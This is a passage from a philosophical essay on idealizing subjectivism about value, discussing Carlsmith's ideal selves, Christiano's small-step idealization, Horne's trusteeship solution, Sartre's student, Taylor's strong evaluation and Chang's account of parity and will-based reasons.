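| R: read everything | The novel opened her eyes, and she would have been foolish to skip it | E(R) = R |
| S: avoid whatever would convert her | The novel would have corrupted her, and she was wise to skip it | E(S) = S |
| D: let copies debate | No debate can take the place of reading the books | E(D) = R |

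*R* and *S* both ratify themselves. One makes Nora an egoist and the other keeps her an altruist, so ratification gives her no way to decide between them. Applying *E* again doesn't help, because the result depends on her starting point, which she is still trying to choose. If she starts with *D*, she moves to *R* and stays there, but if she starts with *S*, she never leaves it.

Two of the three selves recommend *R*, but that majority depends on which procedures she thought of. If she added two more whose selves preferred *S*, the majority would change. She would also need a reason to let the majority decide, and her three ideal selves might disagree about that too.

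In other examples, no procedure would ratify itself. If egoist Nora regretted what reading had done to her and altruist Nora felt that she had been hiding from the truth, *E(R)* would be *S* and *E(S)* would be *R*. Even if exactly one procedure ratified itself, it might be a bad one, since, as Carlsmith points out, brainwashing can pass the test. The test can also rule out better procedures. The copies in *D* fail it because they recognize that they might have missed something, and they would have passed if they had been more pleased with themselves.

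### Checking the checks

Carlsmith also considers a compromise. Nora could begin with a procedure she now trusts and have more ideal versions of herself check each step. In his example, ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and take no step in their reasoning unless another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. It is unclear why she should use ten copies rather than a hundred, or a thousand years rather than a billion. The second group might also make mistakes, so perhaps a third group should check them. But if nobody checks the last group, its mistakes go uncorrected, and if every group has to wait for another's approval, nobody can take the first step.

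Ordinary inquirers face a similar regress and manage to stop. An accountant may check her figures twice and decide that a third check isn't worth the trouble. She might have missed an error, but how much money is in the account doesn't depend on when she stops. The subjectivist, by contrast, says that the outcome of the procedure *makes* things valuable, so if he had stopped after two checks rather than three, different things might have been valuable. He has to describe a perfectly ideal procedure, and it always seems possible to describe a better one. As Carlsmith emphasizes, this problem doesn't come from a shortage of time, computing power, or advisers wiser than we are.

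He might hope that, after enough reflection, all the copies would agree and keep agreeing, however many more we added and whichever procedure we had started with. Nora could then stop worrying about whether to use *R*, *S* or *D*. Carlsmith thinks this may be true, but nothing in subjectivism guarantees it. If coherent altruists and coherent egoists are both possible, each could presumably check her reasoning forever without changing her mind.

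Alternatively, the subjectivist could tolerate some disagreement. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs one must have to be bald. Similarly, Carlsmith's ideal selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them will want him to spend his life eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, whichever of them is best. Arbital suggests a similar policy for an AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes. If people would agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the machine but not intervene over the toppings. Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard, and says he doesn't mind which we get as long as we end up with a nice place to live.

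This seems reasonable when the ideal selves disagree only about minor matters, or when everyone who has to live with the outcome would find any of the options acceptable. Nora's two ideal selves would both advise her against eating bricks, but they disagree about whether she should devote her life to other people. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* distinguishes being uncertain about one's idealized values from having values that are under-defined. If Nora were only uncertain, there would be a verdict she could try to discover and defer to in the meantime, but there is no such verdict if her values are under-defined. She can be tolerant and say that neither life would be a mistake, but she still has to choose which one to live.

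### Small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a more modest use for ideal selves in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He agrees that we can't define the good as whatever an ideal self would judge good, but he thinks the idea is a useful heuristic, especially for people who are too busy fending off catastrophes to work out what is good. We may be able to describe a slightly better version of ourselves whom we would trust more than ourselves, such as one who doesn't have to worry about extinction or destructive conflict. That self could then decide how to improve us further. We would take small steps, with the self at each step ratifying the next, rather than accept just any self-ratifying procedure.

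This differs from self-ratification because the approval comes before the change. A brainwasher can easily arrange for his victim to thank him afterwards, but the victim is much less likely to agree in advance. Nora might begin by taking a quiet month to think. If the rested Nora thought it wise, she could read some history, and after reading it, she could decide what to do next. She would read the novel only if she had already become someone who thought she should.

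Small steps can still add up to a large change. Each version of Nora might approve of the next, though the first would be appalled by the last. Christiano doesn't claim otherwise, and he expects the heuristic to lose its value once we have dealt with our most obvious and urgent problems, since we would then have to decide which further idealizations are best. He also thinks even the simplest steps involve value judgments. People have conflicting desires, and an early step can strengthen some at the expense of others. If Nora spent her month volunteering in a hospital instead of thinking quietly at home, she might want to take a different second step.

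Carlsmith replied that this was a reasonable kind of idealization to defer to. This idealization also bears on the trilemma, which says that a person who uses a standard she already has to choose an ultimate standard is only applying the old one. Nora uses her present values to approve the first step, but she may not be able to foresee the last, and by then she may judge things quite differently. If she would stop as soon as her present altruism objected, altruism is still her ultimate standard. If she is willing to continue past that point, she has given some later self authority that her altruism would not have given it. She then needs a reason to trust the whole series of steps, besides her reasons for taking the first few.

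### Creating a standard

One of Carlsmith's thought experiments shows how trust in an ideal self can fade. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how things would have gone if people had acted differently. It has endless patience but isn't much cleverer than he is. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then supposes the ghost can copy itself, invent any technology, create new kinds of creature and found a civilization, which will eventually report to him on what it values. In his comment, Christiano says he has described something similar. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano set out a precise goal for an AI and claimed only that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

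If Carlsmith treats the civilization's report as defining what is valuable for him, he faces the earlier problems again. The ghosts might have reached a different conclusion if they had started slightly differently, and he can always imagine a more ideal civilization. These problems matter less if he treats the ghosts as advisers. He can learn from them, admire them when they are wise and kind, and defer to them as far as he thinks fit. As they become stranger, he trusts them less, until he can no longer tell whether they have gone wrong. He thinks deciding whether they have would then be more like creating an answer than discovering one.

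Yudkowsky recommends a similar caution about ideal selves who are too different from us to understand. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. Heeding a warning from such selves requires less trust in them than following their instructions.

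Carlsmith argues that some choices can't be a matter of doing what an ideal self would do. Suppose Nora should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation. But she doesn't know what that is, because she is trying to do what she should. She can get out of this loop only by deciding. Not every subjectivist faces this problem. If the ideal self's *desires* are what count, as they are for Brandt, Nora may simply find that she has a desire, without having to decide what to want. But someone still has to say which procedure produces the desires that count.

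Even if every procedure led to the same ideal self, Carlsmith does not think the actual person would have to follow that self. A friend of his was upset that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject this self and the procedures that produced it. If he would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is just another fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. This departs considerably from the view Carlsmith first defines, on which the ideal self's verdict makes things valuable for the friend whether he likes it or not.

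The friend presumably has a reason to reject his Voldemort self, because he hates cruelty. But then he is judging his ideal self by a value he already has. Carlsmith's view, which borrows Ruth Chang's distinction between passive and active ethics, is more radical. He thinks a person must make some choices that create her standard instead of conforming to one. She makes these choices along the way, when she decides which books to read, which feelings to trust and which advisers to consult, as well as at the end, when she has all the information.

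If Nora decides between her altruist and egoist selves in this way, her decision can't be mistaken the way a forecast can, but it might still be a case of picking. Carlsmith suggests that people who make such choices are not indifferent, but this doesn't seem enough to rule out picking. Nora is far from indifferent about becoming an egoist because she is an altruist now. If she decides on that basis, she is applying a standard rather than creating one. If she puts her altruism aside, she needs another reason to favour one self over the other. Carlsmith has no worked-out answer to this, though he is moderately optimistic that subjectivists can find one.

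## Several ideal selves and one person who must decide

Perhaps Nora doesn't have to work out which ideal self has authority over her, and can just decide who to be. Horne (2022) defends a proposal of this kind in *Too many cooks*. It responds to a problem that philosophers usually raise for people who believe in objective values. There are so many good ways to spend a life that a person's reasons often don't single one out. It is sensible to flip a coin between two equally appealing boxes of cereal, but Horne thinks this is far too casual a way to choose between lives.

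Subjectivists may seem to have less trouble here. The philosopher Joshua Gert, whom Horne quotes, finds it more plausible that all of a person's desires share a single kind of strength than that objective values do. If desires do share one, a subjectivist can compare hers to find out what she has most reason to do. But Horne points out that idealizing her desires makes this harder. Full information removes some options, like drinking the petrol, but adds others, like eating the pineapple, and there are many things a person would love but has never thought of trying.

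### Greenie

Horne's main example is an agent called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and close relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She might satisfy these desires equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-tech investment banker in Brussels. Objectivists and subjectivists could agree about that. But Greenie might also satisfy her desires as an eco-terrorist. She might enjoy planning attacks on coal-fired power stations, make close friends among the other terrorists and feel her life had a purpose. An objectivist can exclude this life because there are reasons not to kill people, whatever Greenie wants. A subjectivist can't exclude it on those grounds if it fits coherently with her desires.

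An ideal self who could survey all these lives might find several of them equally attractive, and then her advice would not help Greenie choose. But Rosati argued that no single viewpoint can take in every life. If so, Greenie has several ideal selves, all idealizations of the same person. The biologist and the conservationist would probably get along, but the terrorist would despise the conservationist for living comfortably and achieving little, and the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence.

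Horne doubts that subjectivists are entitled to assume, as we have so far, that idealizing Greenie preserves as many of her desires as possible. Suppose the banker ruins her health, but has richer experiences and does far more for the environment than the conservationist. If an ideal self can accept worse health in return for these gains, it is unclear why she couldn't stop caring about her health altogether. On Horne's account, Greenie has as many ideal selves as there are consistent sets of her desires and values to start from, and a set may have only one member. If she had only ten values, all compatible, there would be 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such sets.

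### Elegance and closeness

Carlsmith doubted that subjectivists could borrow the physicist's preference for simple theories. Horne raises a different problem for using elegance to rank ideal selves. If elegance is valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes, the subjectivist can't appeal to it. If it is part of what makes a self ideal, then all of Greenie's ideal selves already have it, and the subjectivist can't use it to choose among them. He might reply that elegance comes in degrees and only the most elegant self is truly ideal. This could rule out some candidates, but he would still need to argue that only one remains. A preference for simplicity could also favour the wrong self, the terrorist, because a Greenie who cares only about the environment has simpler values than one who also cares about her parents and friends.

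A more appealing suggestion is that Greenie should follow whichever ideal self is closest to her current self. Horne doubts that this would identify a single self. We could measure closeness by how many of her values an ideal self keeps, or give more weight to the values she holds most strongly, has held longest or derives most of her other values from. Whichever measure we used, several ideal selves might be equally close.

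He also thinks an ideal self has no more authority for being closer to the actual person. We idealize people because they are often ignorant and confused, so it seems odd to favour an ideal self for resembling the ignorant and confused one. And he thinks none of Greenie's ideal selves is more *her* than the others. Each is Greenie with full information and faultless reasoning, so each has an equal claim on her.

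The point about ignorance doesn't seem to show that closeness is irrelevant, because we would use closeness only to choose between selves who no longer make Greenie's mistakes. Suppose two ideal selves know everything and reason perfectly. One still wants to look after Greenie's parents. The other has stopped caring about them, though she learned nothing that gave her a reason to stop, and her concern for them didn't conflict with her other values. If we idealize Greenie to correct her errors, we have no reason to make this extra change. A rule against unnecessary changes seems to follow from the subjectivist's own reason for idealizing, so he need not treat it as an external value.

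Horne might reply that Greenie's present outlook is only a set of psychological facts, with no authority. But a subjectivist has to give it some authority, or a perfectly coherent stranger would have as good a claim on Greenie as her ideal selves have. Still, Greenie could not decide who to be just by following a rule against unnecessary changes. If she can't both look after her parents and work in the Southern Ocean, she has to give up one, and the rule permits either change.

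Some kinds of closeness may matter more than others. Dorsey (2016), in *The Normative Significance of Self*, adapts Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Suppose he privately commits himself to staying. Dorsey finds it plausible that he now has stronger reason to stay, even if he has promised nothing, he still doesn't prefer to stay, and his mother expects him to leave. His mother's welfare was already a reason to stay, and his commitment strengthened it.

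If Greenie has similarly committed herself to looking after her parents, that might count in favour of the ideal selves who would have her do so, whereas a shared liking for granola would not count in an ideal self's favour. But an idealizing subjectivist can't simply adopt Dorsey's view, which assumes that other people's interests give everyone reasons. For the subjectivist, her parents' welfare is valuable relative to Greenie only if an ideal self would value it. If her ideal selves disagree about that, they also disagree about whether she has any reason that her commitment could strengthen.

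### Letting the ideal selves vote

This paper is the first chapter of Horne's dissertation, *Living with ourselves, together* (2023). A theme of the dissertation is that what happens within a person resembles what happens between people more than we usually think. If Greenie's ideal selves disagree as citizens do, perhaps they could vote. Under what Horne calls the democratic solution, each ideal self has one vote, and Greenie should do whichever option wins.

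The simplest rule is plurality, under which each self votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each self ranks all the options. With *n* options, her first choice gets *n* − 1 points, her second gets *n* − 2, and so on down to zero. Ideal selves know their preferences, so they can instantly rank a long list that ordinary voters would find hard to rank.

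These rules can produce different winners. Suppose five of Greenie's ideal selves vote on whether she should be a conservationist, a marine biologist or a terrorist. Three of them rank the options in that order. The other two put the biologist first, the terrorist second and the conservationist last.

Calculation: the same five rankings under two voting rules

| Option | Plurality votes | Borda points |
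|---|---|---|
| Conservationist | 3 | (3 × 2) + (2 × 0) = 6 |
| Marine biologist | 2 | (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7 |
| Terrorist | 0 | (3 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 2 |

The conservationist wins a plurality vote by 3 votes to 2, but the biologist wins the Borda count with 7 points to the conservationist's 6 and the terrorist's 2. Both results are defensible, since a majority prefers the conservationist to either of the others, but two selves rank her last and nobody ranks the biologist last. The Borda result also depends on an option that no self ranks first. Without the terrorist on the ballot, the conservationist would win by 3 points to 2, even though no self would have changed how she ranks the other two.

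Greenie therefore has to choose a voting rule before she can use a vote to decide what to do. She can't choose the rule by holding another vote, for the reason Carlsmith gave. She also has to decide who counts as a separate voter. A biologist who studies seals and one who studies penguins might be two ideal selves or one. If there were two more biologists who voted like the minority, the biologist would win under plurality too.

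Horne suspects that social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, could provide a suitable rule. He also has a hunch that the more radical selves would cancel one another out and leave Greenie with a moderate life. The median voter theorem would support this hunch if her options lay along a single spectrum and the rule always elected whichever option beat every other in a two-way vote. But Horne doubts that careers lie along such a spectrum, and the Borda count does not always elect such an option, as the example shows. A pessimist might add that some lives cannot be ranked, so the vote would settle minor choices, such as what Greenie should have for breakfast, but not what she should do with her life.

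His main objection would apply even if the voting worked perfectly. Greenie could rarely work out how all her ideal selves would vote, so she would seldom know what she had reason to do. If somebody told her the result, she might not care, and this would not seem irrational. The selves who voted for the winner might have had incompatible reasons. Tying her reasons to the vote would therefore weaken the close connection many subjectivists want between people's reasons and what can motivate them.

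Horne doesn't consider this objection decisive, and suggests in a note that an idea of Southwood's might help. Contractualists hold that what people ought to do depends on what they would agree to under suitable conditions. In *Contractualism for us as we are*, Southwood proposes a version modelled on Smith's account of ideal advice, which is meant to be sensitive to what people are actually like. If Greenie's ideal selves voted on what to advise the actual Greenie, they could consider what she can care about, but she would still struggle to find out how they voted.

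### Appointing a trustee

Horne prefers to let Greenie decide. She couldn't possibly know about every one of her ideal selves and the life each had planned for her, but suppose she did, and chose which of them to be. On his *trusteeship solution*, she should do what that self would want her to do. Her reasons depend on which self she *would* choose with that knowledge, so she doesn't need to have made the choice.

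Greenie's ideal self acts as a political trustee, who uses her own judgment about what is good for the people she represents, rather than as a delegate, who follows their instructions. She can therefore decide which ends Greenie should pursue as well as how to pursue them, and she may overrule many of Greenie's present preferences. Greenie chooses this ideal self by considering a whole plan of life, which can lead to a different decision from considering actions one at a time. Greenie might like the idea of sabotaging a power station, for example, but reject the terrorist as an ideal self after considering the rest of that life.

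Horne thinks this gives Greenie an adviser who is wise, because she is ideal, and trustworthy, because she is Greenie. The adviser's verdicts are also less alien to Greenie, since she would have chosen the adviser. He admits that some people might find all their ideal selves repellent, but he expects this to be rare, because ideal selves develop from a person's own desires. He thinks even these people would be better off with a choice, since choosing would give them some ownership of their lives.

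Horne argues that Greenie cannot always avoid an unwelcome verdict by switching between ideal selves, because her choices change which ideal selves she has. Suppose she chooses the conservationist on Monday but starts living as the banker would want on Tuesday. For Horne, Monday's banker is no longer one of her ideal selves, because that banker was an idealization of a Greenie who had not yet committed herself to conservation. By Tuesday, she has made that commitment and may have bought a ticket to Rangat. If one of her ideal selves still favours banking after allowing for the commitment and what she would lose by abandoning it, Horne thinks she makes no mistake by following that self.

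This seems more lenient than his own account allows. According to the trusteeship solution, the trustee has complete discretion over Greenie's life, but Greenie can dismiss her at any time. Suppose Greenie chose the conservationist on Monday. She may have many ideal selves on Tuesday, and she should follow the banker only if she would choose the banker that day, so living like the banker is a mistake if she would still choose the conservationist. But if she would now choose the banker, Monday's choice binds her only through whatever influence it has on Tuesday's.

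### Whether this freedom defeats the purpose

Horne holds that Greenie is completely free to choose which of her ideal selves has authority. One objection is that we idealized her because she was ignorant, inconsistent and weak-willed, so she shouldn't have the final say. He answers that we idealized her to prevent errors like drinking petrol, not to choose between equally ideal lives. Idealization has already removed the misinformed and incoherent options. Someone with a severe allergy might need an expert to cross the dangerous dishes off a menu, but she could then order whatever she liked.

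This is a good answer if it doesn't matter which of the remaining options Greenie chooses, but her errors can still affect her choice. Suppose she nearly drowned as a child and has been afraid of the sea ever since, though the fear would fade if she went through Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. None of her ideal selves is afraid of the sea, but Greenie is, so she rejects the marine biologist. A fear that idealization was supposed to remove has determined which ideal self has authority over her. Horne could accept this, because the other ideal selves are just as well informed as the biologist. But he would have to accept it even if Greenie's fears led her to the terrorist. He does imagine Greenie choosing the terrorist, though out of excitement rather than fear, because she feels she has found what she was always looking for. He uses the example to show that people would not always choose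 the ideal self most like them, but an objectivist would probably take it to show that people should not have this much freedom.

Horne's answer is also hard to reconcile with his case against closeness. He argued there that we can't justify giving priority to the actual self without arguing in a circle or appealing to some external value, yet his own answer gives the actual self the final say. He could reply that the actual self only breaks a tie between equally ideal selves, but closeness was supposed to do no more than that. The two proposals still differ in that Greenie chooses her trustee but doesn't choose which ideal self most resembles her. Horne thinks the choice matters because it respects her autonomy. A subjectivist would then need to explain why the choice matters for someone who doesn't value autonomy.

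The solution also requires that there be one ideal self whom Greenie would choose. Horne recognizes that the original problem would otherwise return. He assumes that she would respond in a definite way, but Carlsmith's doubts about whether people have a settled method of reflection seem to apply here too. Greenie's choice might depend on which self she learned about first, or on how well she understood the options. She could easily misjudge a life from a short description. But if she fully appreciated what every life would be like, she would know more than Rosati thinks any single adviser could, and would hardly be the actual Greenie.

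Suppose, though, that Greenie would choose the conservationist. Horne says she would do so because of how appealing that self is to her now. If it appeals to her because of values she already has, she is applying an existing standard, as the trilemma predicts. Horne's everyday examples seem to work this way. Someone who turns down a high-powered job because she doesn't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it usually knows what she dislikes about that person. If Greenie's present values leave several ideal selves equally appealing, she is free in a more radical sense, but Horne then has to explain how her choice differs from flipping a coin.

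## Choosing when reasons do not settle the matter

If Greenie's reasons leave several lives open to her, the trilemma implies that she can do no more than pick one. Horne's and Carlsmith's views both require her to do more than that. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes create their standards by choosing. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people are in this position whenever they make a moral choice, but he denied that they choose on a whim.

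### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a student who asked him for advice during the Second World War. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother was grieving too, and she was on bad terms with her husband, who was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. She lived only for the student. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left he might help a whole nation, or he might spend the war waiting in a Spanish camp or filling in forms in an office.

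Sartre argues that no doctrine could settle whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to fight. A Christian should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but the student could not tell which road was harder, or whether he owed more love to his mother or to his fellow patriots. Kant's ethics requires him to treat people as ends and never as means, but he risked treating the people fighting for him as means if he stayed, and his mother as one if he left.

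The student concluded that he should follow his feelings, and stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre objects that the student could find out whether he loved her that much only by staying, so he could not use that love to decide. This seems exaggerated, since the student might already have made many sacrifices for her and learned something from them. But even if he could measure his feelings exactly, he would still have to decide whether to follow the stronger one.

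The student could not avoid the decision by asking for advice either. To consult a priest, he would have to choose one, and in wartime France some priests supported the resistance while others collaborated. He would know roughly what each would tell him. Sartre told him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent." Nora has the same difficulty with her ideal selves, because she knows what the altruist and the egoist would advise before she decides which to consult.

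Sartre gives several reasons why such a choice is not a whim. The student can't avoid it, since doing nothing would also be a choice, and he is fully responsible for it. He also affirms the value of what he chooses for everyone, not just for himself. Sartre compares him to a painter. Nobody blames a painter for working without rules set in advance, or asks which picture he ought to have painted, but we can judge whether the finished picture is coherent.

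These remarks show that the student's choice is serious, but people can also pick when a lot is at stake, as with the two doors. The comparison with painting is more promising, because a half-finished picture gives the painter reasons for his next stroke. If the student stays, he may find that caring for his mother fits with other things he does and gives him reasons to go on. But a painter has no such reasons when the canvas is blank, and the student might find a soldier's life just as coherent.

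### What the dilemma presupposes

In "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?", Charles Taylor argues that Sartre misunderstands his own example. The student has a dilemma only because his mother and his country both have claims on him before he chooses. If his choice created those claims, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that one of them no longer counted, or give himself an agonizing one about whether to buy an ice cream. Sartre says elsewhere in the lecture that when people choose one course over others, they realize "it has value only because it is chosen". But the student surely doesn't think that his mother's happiness matters only if he chooses to stay with her.

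Taylor calls the attitudes behind such claims *strong evaluations*. In strong evaluation, a person judges her desires as admirable or base, brave or cowardly, and so takes a view of what kind of person to be. In weak evaluation, she only works out what she wants most, as when she decides whether to swim before or after lunch. If the timid man who admires courage only weighed his desires, he could stop wanting to be brave whenever it became inconvenient, without losing anything. Because he evaluates his desires strongly, he would see giving up on courage as another act of cowardice.

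According to Middelkoop, Taylor rejects Sartre's theory because people can make a radical choice only on the basis of strong evaluations, which Sartre ignores. Someone who suspended all his strong evaluations to choose a new set would have no basis for the choice. He would not be torn between his mother and his country, because neither would make any claim on him. Nora is in the same position when she puts both altruism and egoism aside, so Taylor's argument supports the trilemma's conclusion that she can then only pick.

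Sartre could give up the idea that the student invents both claims and still hold that nothing ranks one above the other. His arguments about Christian and Kantian ethics support this weaker view equally well. Taylor would then be right about where the student's reasons come from, but the student would still not know what to do.

Taylor's alternative to radical choice is to re-examine one's deepest evaluations. A person can't do this from a neutral position, because these evaluations are what she judges by. But she may have only a rough sense of what matters to her, and she can ask whether she has described it correctly. Sartre's student might ask whether he wants to defend France or mainly wants revenge and adventure, and whether he would stay with his mother out of devotion or out of fear. A better description of his motives might change how he feels about them, so he would be partly discovering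 what he values and partly forming it. Taylor thinks people have a responsibility to themselves to re-evaluate in this way, and Middelkoop describes doing so continuously as a state of openness to new ways of living.

Like Ben-Menahem's comparison with scientific theories, this gives us a reason to doubt premise 3 of the trilemma. Nora would use her present values to examine her present values, but she would not have to treat any of them as final. She might realize that her altruism was partly a wish to be needed, and change it. But the egoist who had read the novel could describe her own conversion as the same kind of re-evaluation, in which she finally admitted what she cared about. And the student might examine both claims with complete honesty and find that each mattered as much as he had thought.

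### Options that are neither better nor equal

Suppose the student does find this. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) asks what makes such decisions hard. Her main example is a choice between a career in law, which would give a person the financial security she craves, and one in philosophy, which would be intellectually exciting. If neither career is better for her, we may think they must be equally good, in which case she could toss a coin. The *small-improvement argument* suggests that they are not:

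1. Neither career is better for her than the other.
2. The legal career would be better than it now is if it came with a slightly higher salary.
3. Even with the higher salary, the legal career would not be better for her than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would be better than the other.
5. So the two careers are not equally good.

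A shopper choosing between two identical tins has a reason to take one if it becomes a few pence cheaper. But when someone can't decide between careers in law and philosophy, an extra thousand pounds a year in one of them usually doesn't settle the choice.

A sceptic could say that one career is better and she just doesn't know which. If she is very unsure, she may remain unsure after a small improvement to one of them. This is a serious objection to the first premise, since her inability to rank the careers doesn't show that neither is better. Chang denies that ignorance is what makes choices hard, and people who learn a great deal about two careers often find the decision no easier. But this is not conclusive, since facts about which life is better may be hard to learn.

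Even if the careers are not equally good, they might be incomparable, meaning that no comparison of their value holds. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) uses a second argument, the *chaining argument*, which argues that apparently incomparable things can be compared. A dismal career in philosophy, with no permanent job and hardly any pay, would clearly be worse for her than the legal career, so those two are comparable. If its pay and prospects improved a little at a time, it would eventually become the philosophy career she is considering. It is hard to believe that any one of these small improvements would make it incomparable with law. However, the argument resembles a well-known fallacy, since it is also hard to believe that losing any one hair makes a man bald.

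Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides one being better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. She explains parity in terms of how large the difference in value between two things is and whether it favours either of them. A bowl of lemon sorbet is tastier than a saucer of mud, so the difference favours the sorbet. There is zero difference in tastiness between the sorbet and itself. The difference between the sorbet and a slice of apple pie favours neither, but it isn't zero, because the sorbet is tart and refreshing while the pie is sweet and comforting. Things may be on a par when they have very different qualities but roughly similar overall value, like an original but poorly developed essay and a solid but unoriginal one that both deserve a B.

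Chang matches each relation with a response:

| How two options relate | Does the difference favour one? | Is the difference greater than zero? | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference in value to assess | There is no difference in value to assess | Plump for either |

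To *plump* is to take an option arbitrarily when no reasons bear on how the options compare. Chang distinguishes this from picking, in which a person concludes that two options are equally good and then takes either. If there were no reasons or values before the student chose, as Sartre maintains, the student could only plump. If Taylor is right that both claims already bind him, his options may be on a par.

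### Creating a reason by committing oneself

Suppose the woman choosing between law and philosophy has found that the careers are on a par. Chang thinks she can still make philosophy the career she has most reason to choose. Her *given* reasons, which don't depend on her will, include the excitement of philosophy and the security of law. If she commits herself to intellectual excitement, she creates an additional, *will-based* reason to be a philosopher, and may then have more reason on balance to be a philosopher than a lawyer. Someone else in her position could commit herself to financial security and have most reason to be a lawyer. *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (Chang, 2009) suggests that this is why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street while others have most reason to teach or go scuba diving.

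She might also *drift* into law because it was easiest or would please her parents, without committing herself to anything about it. Chang considers drifting rational, yet she thinks it would be irrational to toss a coin between careers that are on a par. It isn't obvious why drifting would be more rational than tossing a coin, since neither involves a commitment.

Our commitments to other people may make the idea that we can create reasons seem less strange. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, imagines that you have been casually seeing a man called Harry, who is now in hospital, heavily sedated. His bedpan is full and no nurse is in sight. You might reasonably think that emptying it is the nurses' job. But if you had committed yourself to Harry, the full bedpan might strike you as a reason to empty it yourself, even if you had not promised him anything or told him about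 your commitment.

Chang argues that committing yourself to Harry is not the same as believing that your relationship with him is especially valuable. Suppose your exact double is in an identical relationship with Harry's double. It could be rational for you to commit yourself and for your double not to. But you have the same evidence, so it would be odd if it were rational for only one of you to believe that the relationship was especially valuable. A commitment is not a desire either, because you can decide to commit yourself to Harry but can't want something just by deciding to. Chang also argues that a commitment is not an intention or policy to help Harry, because she doubts that either could explain why you have a reason to help him.

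According to Chang, you commit yourself to Harry by willing his interests to be reasons for you. She compares this to stipulating the meaning of a word. You can stipulate that "glig" means a philosophy paper that is clear, interesting and insightful, and it then has that meaning when you use it.

Anyone who wills something to be a reason presupposes that she can create reasons, but she might be wrong, just as people who dance to bring rain may be wrong to think they can. Chang's argument that we can create reasons proceeds by elimination:

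1. Committing yourself to someone gives you reasons you would not otherwise have.
2. To commit yourself is to will something to be a reason.
3. Either some principle independent of your will gives you a reason when you do this, or your willing is itself what makes the thing a reason.
4. Such a principle would be very strange, because it would give you a reason on condition that you tried to create one, which according to the principle you can't do.
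5. So your willing is itself what makes the thing a reason.

The first premise is easiest to accept when two people have a history together and rely on each other, but those facts might themselves explain why they have special reasons. Chang mentions that you could also commit yourself to Brad Pitt while alone in your living room, but it is much less clear that you would then have a new reason to give him your kidney. The premise is more plausible for personal projects. A woman who has committed herself to learning the piano seems to have a reason to practise tonight that an equally musical friend who has made no such commitment lacks.

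We might also suspect that a commitment counts the same consideration twice. Chang makes this complaint about Joseph Raz's view that a person can rationally choose a pear over an incomparable banana because she wants the pear. If wanting the pear matters, Chang says, it should have counted when the person compared the fruits, and we should have concluded that the pear was better. If it didn't matter then, counting it now changes the choice she faces. Chang's own view seems open to a similar complaint, because the excitement of philosophy counted when the woman compared her careers and counts again when she commits to it. Chang replies that one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources. Excitement was a given reason, and it also becomes a will-based reason when the woman commits to it. This answers the complaint if commitments can be a source of reasons, so the reply depends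 on the argument above.

### Whether a commitment is a pick

If Chang is right, a commitment affects what a person has reason to do afterwards. Suppose a woman chooses a career in philosophy over one in law by tossing a coin, and a law firm calls the next day to repeat its offer. She could accept without making a mistake, since the careers are still on a par. If she had instead committed herself to philosophy, she would have most reason to refuse.

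She could also withdraw her commitment, perhaps even the next moment, and the reason it created would disappear. Chang doesn't think this makes commitments trivial, because people usually act on them in ways that create given reasons too. If Harry has come to rely on you, you may have to make amends to him, or even do some of what he expected, after you have withdrawn your commitment.

Chang thinks it is misguided to ask why the woman committed herself to excitement rather than security. A person can have given reasons to commit herself instead of tossing a coin, such as the value of having some control over what she has most reason to do. But reasons don't guide her in willing one thing rather than another to be a reason, just as they don't guide her in deciding what "glig" will mean. If they did, we could ask what made those reasons authoritative, and there would be a regress.

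This avoids the regress, but nothing favoured philosophy over law when she made the commitment. The reason she created can't have favoured philosophy then, because it didn't exist until she committed herself. If she cites that reason to explain her commitment, she is reasoning in the circle that premise 4 of the trilemma describes. She can now choose her career for a reason, but she seems to have picked her commitment without one. The comparison with stipulation reinforces this impression, because deciding which sound to use for a new word is a good example of picking.

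Chang could reply that a person who picks treats her options as interchangeable, while a person who commits herself puts her will behind one of them. This seems to be a real difference, and it helps explain why someone who flipped a coin between two careers would strike us as frivolous. It gives us reason to doubt premise 5, according to which every selection without a deciding standard is a pick. But it doesn't give the woman a reason to make this commitment rather than another, and premise 1 requires such a reason for a rational choice. To defend her choice as rational, we would have to say that she can choose rationally without such a reason, provided that her given reasons permit what she does.

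### Whether a bad choice could justify itself

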